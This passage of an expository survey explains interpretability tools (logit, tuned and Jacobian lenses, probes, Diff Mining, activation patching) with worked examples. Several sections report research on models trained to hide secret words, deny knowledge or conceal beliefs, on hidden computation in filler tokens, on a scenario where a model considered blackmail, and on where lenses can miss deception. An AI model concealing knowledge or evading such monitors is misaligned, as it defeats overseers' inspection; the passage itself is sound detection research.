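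When the model had to repeat a German, French or Russian word, the probability of the English equivalent still tended to rise first. Literal translation doesn't easily explain this, since copying a word doesn't require translating it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model must first understand that the task is to copy, and that it does so using English-leaning concepts. In the same task, Chinese words rose alongside English ones. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian, so the way the tokenizer splits other languages may partly explain why English rose first.

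These measurements can't show whether the English-looking part of the hidden state has any effect, because the researchers only read the states and didn't change them.

### Models trained to hide a word

To test whether a lens recovers something real, researchers need a case where they know the answer but the model's output doesn't reveal it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created 20 such cases by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each model learned to give hints about one secret word without saying it, even if a user guessed correctly. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to imitate.

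Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens after layer 32, averaged each token's probability over all positions in the model's answer, and discarded the tokens that the answer contained. They took the remaining tokens with the highest averages as guesses. A second method used sparse autoencoder features from the same layer. The remaining methods needed only the model's text. Each had ten tries per model, and the table shows how often at least one try succeeded and how often a single try did.

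| Method | At least one of ten tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting its answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
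| Autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |

The logit lens found the secret word in 7 of the 20 models with one guess per try, and in 15 (75%) with five. Five guesses per try can total 50 candidates per model, so the 75% isn't directly comparable with the results of methods that guessed once. The researchers picked layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there, which may also inflate the result.

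The output revealed more than the direct questions suggest, since another model could work out the word from the hints in 19 cases. Cywiński and colleagues give this method little weight because a model with a hidden aim would not give hints. The forced opening is more relevant to what token probabilities reveal. The secret word had almost no probability when the model was free to refuse, but after a few turns of play and a few forced words it was often the most probable next token. As with the extended logit matrix, longer continuations revealed information that a single set of probabilities did not show.

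A follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), found the same ranking of methods with harder secrets. One model answered as though the user were a particular gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Another followed encoded instructions that it would not decode for the user. Cywiński and colleagues gave the results of each method to a smaller model, which tried to guess the secret. Methods that wrote part of the model's reply for it worked best in all three settings. The logit lens and autoencoders also raised the guesser's success rate consistently, but by less. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, the lens showed words related to "female" while the model was writing that it had no information about the user's gender.

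Fine-tuning on a few hundred similar conversations can leave an unusually strong trace in a model's hidden states, which would make lenses seem more effective than they are. So in the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data for the secret-word and gender models.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer method tries to keep the tuned lens's correction for depth without its habit of filling in the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and use it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has the same form as the other two:

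J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Each entry in the J-lens's matrix J measures the average change in one coordinate of the last hidden state for a small change in one coordinate of the earlier hidden state. If raising the first coordinate of the earlier state by 0.01 raises the second coordinate of the last state by 0.02 on average, the corresponding entry is 2. The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects on the current position and all later ones. A word can therefore rank high in the J-lens because the hidden state makes the model more likely to write it at some point, even if not next. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged.

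In the toy example where the second layer adds (0.5, 1) to every hidden state, changing the hidden state doesn't change what the layer adds. J therefore leaves the direction of (1.5, 0) unchanged, and the J-lens and the logit lens both give "midnight" a probability of 0.088. The tuned lens gives it 0.245. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that, in the early layers of the real model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b, which is the same for every text.

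They compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked that concept highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens came last. On a prompt that required the model to get from a planet to its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but meaningless fragments earlier. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The order reversed when the researchers measured agreement with the model's actual next-token probabilities, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst.

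The J-lens gives each token a direction, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of a hidden state accounts for at most 10% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

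### Swapping an unspoken concept

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors each hidden state contained and swapped the two amounts at every position, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

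Across 50 prompts of this type, replacing the intermediate concept with a random alternative made the answer matching that alternative the most probable one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector contains some "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly. Swaps along J-lens vectors worked substantially more often than swaps along the vectors of the other two lenses.

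In another test, the researchers built a representation of each concept without a lens, by averaging hidden states over different prompts that implied it. They split each representation into its J-space part, which accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

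They tried the same kind of swap on the English words that appear in intermediate layers. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing these English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"), so the English-looking part of the state did affect the answer in this case. The swap doesn't settle which of the two readings of Wendler and colleagues' result is right, because the vector for the English word "big" may also be the model's vector for the concept. It is also a single example in a different model.

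Other swaps show that a correct readout can be irrelevant to what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, not Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on it.

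The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line's length, the count appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines. The lens showed the line's length only when the model had to state it or reason with it.

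In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. Over the widest range, accuracy fell close to zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. The researchers suggest that the written steps store intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

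The J-lens also helps explain the white bear experiments, in which Ramnauth and Scassellati could not separate the effect of forbidding a concept from the effect of mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt only mentioned the concept while the model copied an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the readouts about as often when the prompt told the model not to think about it as when the prompt only mentioned it. It appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. The mention itself seems to put the concept there, and the wording of the instruction affects how much of it remains.

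### What a lens can miss or add

Every lens translates hidden states into the model's output vocabulary, so its readouts are bound to look like output. For the tuned lens, this is a direct result of training. The J-lens avoids that training, but its definition still selects directions that affect what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this partly builds in a link between J-lens readouts and what a model can report. They answer the objection with tests like the spider and ant one, where the swapped word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer but swapping it still changes the result.

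Concepts without a single-token name are harder to read. In a test scenario where a model considered blackmail, the J-lens could show only the fragments "black" and "ext". To get round this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of passages that the word would naturally complete, and compared this with the average for other words. The template lens showed "blackmail" directly. Swapping its Tchaikovsky and Beethoven vectors changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do this. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, like the tuned lens, and it can find only words on its list. Neither method shows how concepts relate to one another, so a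 readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which of them is a property of which.

A lens may also create some of the structure it appears to reveal. There are more J-lens vectors than coordinates, so some sum of them can reproduce any hidden state exactly, often in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted only the vectors that improved the fit more than random directions did, which gave about 25 at a typical position. They also report that content appears in the J-lens only after the first third of the network, which could reflect the model itself or a failure of the lens in early layers. To check, they fed the model blends of two country names and measured the hidden states without any lens. In early layers the states shifted gradually with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they jumped from one country to the other. This is evidence of a change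 in the model at that depth, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether earlier layers hold concepts in a form the lens cannot detect.

The researchers also say they cannot interpret some readouts, and they have not measured how often this happens. A reader who scans a list of top tokens for familiar ideas will tend to notice the ones that fit. Swapping concepts is a better check than judging plausibility, but the swaps often fail. When the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 with a swap of double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors it uses for them may not match those of the number tokens.

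Most of these results come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect, but the company has released the code and prompts. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as a low-compute way to flag conversations in which a model may be deceiving someone. They don't claim that a readout showing no signs of deception rules it out, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

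## What probes recover from hidden states and from logits

Researchers can use a probe to look for any property they can label, such as the colour of an object in a picture, whereas a lens shows only what the unembedding turns into vocabulary tokens. Probes work on logits as well as on hidden states, so researchers can train them for the same property at several stages of the calculation and compare how much of it they can recover at each one.

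### How a probe works

The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight fitted to labelled examples, adds the products, and uses the total as an estimate or compares it with a threshold.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can also compute part of the answer itself. Suppose a model reads "7 + 5" and stores 7 in one coordinate and 5 in another. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on each coordinate returns 12, even though the model has not added the numbers. A probe with hidden layers can compute far more than a sum, so its success is weaker evidence about the model. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the property in a form that the probe cannot read.

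### A one-word answer about a picture

Fedzechkina and colleagues chose a task whose answer needs very little information. They showed pictures to three open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". Many of the pictures were computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The researchers also added random noise or blur to copies of the pictures, which pushed the models from "Yes" towards "No".

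They recorded the hidden states and logits from which each model produced its answer, then trained linear probes to predict how noisy the picture was, what the object in the question (the target) looked like, and what else was in the scene. They also used the tuned lens to follow the logits of "Yes" and "No" through every layer.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Lower is better in the two error columns, and colour accuracy is averaged over the eight colours.

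| What the probe received | Noise level (error) | Target colour (accuracy) | Number of other objects (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state from the best layer | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "No" at every layer, by tuned lens | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Top two logits | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Logits of all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.67 |
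| About as many logits as layers | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The same, with only the top 20 visible | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.55 |

A probe can recover almost nothing about the target's colour from the top two logits, but it can recover nearly as much from 30 to 40 logits as from the best hidden state. Each extra logit gives the probe another measurement of the last hidden state.

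The probes could have learned some colours from the question, since "Is there a blue sphere" already names the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore scored colour, size and material separately for questions that mentioned them and questions that didn't. The probes did better on mentioned properties, but they also predicted unmentioned ones above chance from the logits for spellings of "yes" and "no", and with high accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers. The researchers could not run this check for shape because every question named it, so the hidden-state probes' perfect scores for shape may come entirely from the wording.

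Less information about the other objects reached the logits. The researchers tested whether a probe could detect if any of these objects had a given colour, size, material or shape, with chance at 0.50 for each property. Probes on Qwen's best hidden state scored between 0.65 and 0.87, while probes on the top two logits scored exactly 0.50. Even with 15 times as many logits as layers, scores for two of the four properties stayed within a point of chance.

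Results were similar for photographs. A probe on Qwen's best hidden state could tell with 0.94 accuracy whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else, such as a bicycle. A probe on the top two logits reached 0.50, and one on 13 times as many logits as the model has layers reached 0.92.

The researchers imitated a service that returns only the top 20 logits, which belong to different tokens for different questions, by replacing all the remaining logits with the lowest visible value. Accuracy fell to 0.48 for the target's colour and 0.58 for the presence of a person, which is above chance but far below the accuracy with the full set of logits. Exploiting the leak also requires labelled examples. In two tests, the probes beat chance with as few as 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000.

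Fedzechkina and colleagues also compared the tuned lens with an equal number of final logits. The lens followed two tokens through every layer, giving two numbers per layer. The final logits did better on the target's colour (0.85 against 0.62) and slightly worse on the count of other objects. A user with enough final logits can therefore learn about as much as someone who applies this lens to the model's internals, but less than someone who can probe the hidden states directly.

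Probes predicted noise only weakly from the top two logits, although the researchers also write that they can do so "with high accuracy." On the generated scenes, using the top two logits reduced the error from 1.00 to 0.77 or 0.78 in all three models, while using hidden states reduced it to 0.01. When identifying which of three kinds of noise a picture had, probes scored 0.37 with Qwen's top two logits, barely above the chance level of 0.33. They scored 0.49 with LLaVA's and 0.51 with Llama's.

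One likely reason is that a model can answer "No" either because noise hides the object or because the object isn't there, and the researchers trained these probes on both kinds of question. Adding the other spellings of "yes" and "no" reduced the error to 0.10 for Qwen, 0.21 for Llama and 0.39 for LLaVA. Small differences between "No", "no" and "NO" apparently distinguish cases in which the model gives the same answer.

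### Different states behind the same prediction

In the picture experiment, probes given more logits recovered more of the information in the hidden state. Some information may never reach the logits because it is useful only for predicting later tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by training small transformers on sequences from random processes with known rules.

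One of their example processes repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. After "01", the next token is the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the next token could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the histories become "010", which must be followed by 0, and "100", which must be followed by 1. The correct next-token probabilities after "01" and "10" are therefore identical, but a good predictor has to treat the two histories differently one step later.

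An observer who knows the rules can keep track of this with a belief state, a list of probabilities for the hidden states the process might be in. If the current belief is the row vector η and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process writes x and moves from one hidden state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. After "10", the illustrated process is equally likely to be about to write the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Seeing a 0 next rules out the fixed 1, so the belief then assigns all its probability to one hidden state.

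When a process has three hidden states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, which generates the letters A, B and C, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's last hidden state, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points formed the fractal. They still did when the map was fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences before fitting, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not created the pattern.

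For Mess3, the next-token probabilities largely preserve the distances between beliefs, so this result does not show that the hidden state contains more than those probabilities. The Random-Random-XOR process is a better test because many of its 36 possible belief states have the same next-token probabilities. It generates two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

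The researchers could not read this geometry from any single layer, including the last. They found it only after joining the hidden states of all the layers into one long vector. The network had apparently dropped the distinctions that did not affect the next token before the unembedding, so a linear probe on all the logits would have little chance of recovering them. Extending the text would reveal them, as with "010" and "100" in the simpler process.

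Joining the layers gives the linear map more inputs, which makes a good fit easier. The processes also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so accurate prediction does not require the geometry they found.

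### Digits that are not yet due

Models do not always work out in advance what they will write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026) trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some wrote the answer one digit at a time, and others wrote it as a single token. The researchers varied the format of the question separately, so some models read whole numbers and wrote digits, and others did the reverse.

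In one experiment, the digits of every number were reversed, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This lets a model start with the ones digit, as people do when adding on paper, and work out each digit without needing the later ones. Linear probes were used to test whether each digit of the answer could be recovered from the hidden states at the equals sign, before the model began to write the answer.

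In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes recovered the first digit, but their scores for the other two stayed near chance (0.10) in every layer. In models that wrote the whole number at once, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The format of the question made little difference. The hidden state at the equals sign therefore held roughly the part of the answer needed for the next token.

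The result changed when the researchers restored the normal order. In 358 + 267 = 625, the first digit is 6 rather than 5 because the tens column carries a 1. A model must therefore work out something about the tens before it writes the hundreds, even though training at that step rewards only the hundreds digit. The probe's accuracy on the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that read and wrote digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models that read whole numbers and wrote digits. On the third digit, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 in the models that read digits, but from 0.18 to 0.56 in those that read whole numbers.

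Baeumel and colleagues conclude that models compute future digits when the current digit depends on them, and they see no contradiction with Shai and colleagues' findings. Shai and colleagues propose that the hidden states at each position contain everything about the past that the model needs to predict the future. Hidden states could meet this requirement by containing the numbers in the question but not their sum. If the model can look back at 347 and 231, it can wait to compute the tens digit until it has to output that digit.

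Baeumel and colleagues stress that failed probes don't prove that information is absent. They also tried nonlinear probes, which gave the same overall result, making it less likely that the later digits were present in a more complicated form. This check matters because linear probes can miss information that is there. Models that read and wrote whole numbers got the units digit right 86% of the time, so the information had to be present in some form, but linear probes could read it only partly, while nonlinear probes did much better.

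### Steps hidden behind meaningless tokens

A transformer can also do useful computation at filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. The model runs all its layers at every dot, and the answer position can attend to the results.

In early tests, commercial models showed no benefit from filler tokens such as dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if their training included worked steps that a model could carry out in parallel. One model, trained on a mixture of filler and more flexible written reasoning, was over 95% accurate, and still 93.0% accurate with only a tenth of the dots. This suggests that it hardly used them, so a correct answer after a row of dots doesn't prove that the dots helped.

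In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) studied models trained on filler in place of written reasoning, and recovered the missing characters without any loss of performance by using the logit lens and examining how tokens ranked. When a model chooses the most probable token and writes a filler dot, the dot must rank first. Any sign of the hidden step in the final probabilities must then be lower in the ranking, where someone who reads only the text can't see it.

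Large models now benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Dots, letters and counting worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help.

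The logit lens showed intermediate results at the filler positions. In the sums of two facts, one number tended to appear at the first few dots and the other at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

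To test whether the answer depended on these values, Brauer and colleagues took two questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the keys and values stored at the dots for one question with those from the other. The correct answer to the other question then rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The shift in rank shows that the swap affected the probabilities much more often than it changed the model's answer.

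The researchers also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the network, subtracted the average result across questions to remove formatting tokens, and added up the scores. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked what the first model had been thinking about. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V3 on the two-fact sums it answered correctly.

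| What the reader received | Both numbers identified |
|---|---|
| No reader; both numbers are the two highest-scoring numeric tokens | 35.2% |
| Sonnet with all 50 tokens | 82.3% |
| Sonnet with the numeric tokens only | 36.4% |
| Sonnet with all 50 tokens, but random numbers in place of the correct two | 39.2% |

Brauer and colleagues interpret the last two rows as evidence that Sonnet selects from numbers already on the list instead of generating them. The final row is also partial evidence against this, because Sonnet still identified both numbers in 39.2% of cases after the researchers had removed them from the list. It presumably inferred them from words such as the elements' names, since tungsten's atomic number is 74. If so, Sonnet computed part of the answer itself, much as the linear probe did when it added 7 and 5.

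The equations are a cleaner test because their variable names are meaningless and their numbers are random, so general knowledge does not help. The correct intermediate value was among the two highest-scoring numbers in 82.1% of cases without Sonnet and 82.6% with it. These percentages do not measure how much a user could recover from the final probabilities alone, because the method adds up scores from many layers.

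### What fine-tuning leaves in the logits

Logits can also reveal something about how a model was trained. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They run both on the same ordinary web text and compute, for each token v and context x,

Δᵛ(x) = fine-tuned model's logit for v − base model's logit for v

At each position, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token makes this list over the first 30 positions of about 1,000 texts. A token whose logit fine-tuning has raised slightly at almost every position will have a high count, even if it never becomes likely enough to appear in the model's answers.

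In the toy model, suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "hill" from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of "time" falls from 0.665 to 0.629, but it is still the most probable token, so greedy decoding produces the same text. The logit differences are 0, 0 and 0.5, which show that "hill" changed. The differences in log-probability are −0.06, −0.06 and 0.44. They rank the tokens in the same order because each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in a given context. The count therefore works as well with complete lists of log-probabilities.

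Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained this version to hold 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and had then trained it to hide those beliefs. Tokens for "AI" were among the 100 largest increases at about 60% of positions, and " chocolate" was among them at 12.5%. One of the hidden beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The method found tokens related to about a third of the 52 beliefs. Which tokens it found also depended on the text. Multilingual text brought out names of colours, which fit a belief about Spanish answers, and arithmetic problems brought out "odds", which fit one about probabilities.

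These tokens usually indicate a topic rather than a belief. "Aluminum" and "atomic" suggest chemistry, but not that reward models supposedly score responses higher for putting an element's atomic number in brackets. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they already had the list of beliefs, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" with a belief about discussions of technology. With 52 topics, a few tokens would probably fit by chance. The top tokens also include "for", "in" and "to", which an investigator would have to ignore.

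Other cases are easier to interpret. One model had learned to prefer cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". In a version of the secret-word game where the word was "smile", the 20 highest-ranked tokens included "selfies" and "emojis" but not "smile". When the researchers compared a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with its base model, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Training on those traces had made such words more likely even in text that called for no reasoning.

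The researchers also compared Diff Mining with a method that averages differences between hidden states and reads the result through the logit lens. They used models fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture. Logits cannot contain more information than the last hidden state, because they are computed from it, but averaging hidden-state differences before reading them can hide weak or varied effects that a count over thousands of positions picks up.

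An investigator needs the full logits of both the original and fine-tuned models, which must share a tokenizer. If a service returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, a word such as "chocolate" will be missing from most of these lists for ordinary text, even if fine-tuning has consistently raised its logit.

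## Changing activations and measuring the output

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter hidden states and check whether the token probabilities change. The result depends on which values they substitute and how they measure the change. A poorly chosen measure can show no effect even when the internal effect is large.

### Activation patching step by step

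Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The method takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the "clean" one, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, the "corrupted" one, and record the output.
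3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its saved value from the first run. The rest of the network continues from there.

If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the second, the overwritten activation carries information about the landmark that affects the answer. Researchers then repeat the third run for every other head, layer or position they want to test.

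The pair of prompts determines what the method can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces information about the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces information about the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" traces which fact the model looks up. The method can't find parts that do the same thing in both runs, so comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't find the parts that determine that the answer should be a country.

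The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, shows which ones are enough to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, shows which ones are necessary to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any of them changes the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't restore the answer because "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron does because its clean activation already includes the result of the earlier steps.

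The reverse happens when either of two parts can produce the output alone. Noising one of them has no effect because the other still works, whereas denoising either one restores the output, so both can be identified.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping the words. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of patching the feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text. In another task, noise made an attention head appear harmful when it normally helps. They recommend swapping words instead.

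### Three measures of the same change

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a researcher could measure the probability of "Paris", the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", or the KL divergence between the whole output distribution and that of the clean run. These measures can disagree badly. Suppose only two tokens can come next. The probability of the first then depends only on the gap between their logits:

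p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The table compares two patches that each add 2 to the gap.

| Measure | Gap from 0 to 2 | Gap from 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.9975 → 0.9997 |
| Rise in its log-probability | 0.57 | 0.002 |
| Rise in the logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| KL divergence of the new distribution from the old | 0.33 | 0.0015 |

Both patches multiply the odds by 7.39. In a plot of probabilities, the first would look important and the second negligible, though they differ only in the token's starting probability. Log-probability works better for unlikely tokens, since moving the logit gap from −8 to −6 raises the log-probability by almost 2, but it barely changes when the token's probability is already close to 1. Accuracy is even cruder, because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

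*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit difference, because most effects of patching add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. Logit difference also cancels out changes that help both answers equally. For example, in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The logit difference between the two names reveals the parts of the model that help choose between them and leaves out those that make every name more likely.

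Logit difference doesn't measure changes to tokens outside the chosen pair. In the toy model, raising the logit of "hill" from 0 to 5 leaves the difference between "time" and "midnight" at 1, but the probability of "time" falls from 0.665 to 0.047. KL divergence detects this change (it is 2.2 between the old and new distributions) but doesn't show which token became more likely.

Zhang and Nanda tested all three measures on GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved, including three "name movers", which copy the correct name to the output, and two "negative name movers", which make that name less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With swapped names, they detected both negative heads using logit difference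 or KL divergence, but only one using probability.

Probability can miss a harmful head partly because the correct name is already unlikely in the corrupted run, so the head can lower its probability only slightly. Lowering the logit difference from −4 to −6 reduces the probability only from 0.018 to 0.002. Logit difference is a better measure, but searches using either measure found only one of the three name movers.

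### Parts that cancel out or fill in

Negative heads show that different computations can produce the same final probability. The toy model's "midnight" could have a logit of 1 because no part of the network contributed much to it, or because one part added 4 and another subtracted 3. Its probability is 0.245 in both cases. But in the second case, removing the part that subtracted 3 raises the probability to 0.867, and removing the part that added 4 lowers it to 0.006.

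In 2023, McDougall and colleagues worked out what one such head in GPT-2 Small does, and called it copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" and the head lowers its logit. A low final probability for a repeated word can therefore mean that earlier layers predicted the word and a later head suppressed it.

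Later layers can also make up for a missing part. In the task with John and Mary, removing a name mover causes "backup" heads, which normally contribute little, to take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect. A head that adds 3 to the logit gap would then seem to add only 0.9. If the gap started at 8, removing the head would lower the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9992, and a researcher who looked only at probabilities would probably dismiss the head as unimportant.

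McDougall and colleagues traced part of this compensation to copy suppression. A suppressing head responds to what earlier layers predict, so removing the head that promotes "Mary" also reduces the suppression of "Mary", which accounts for some of the apparent backup.

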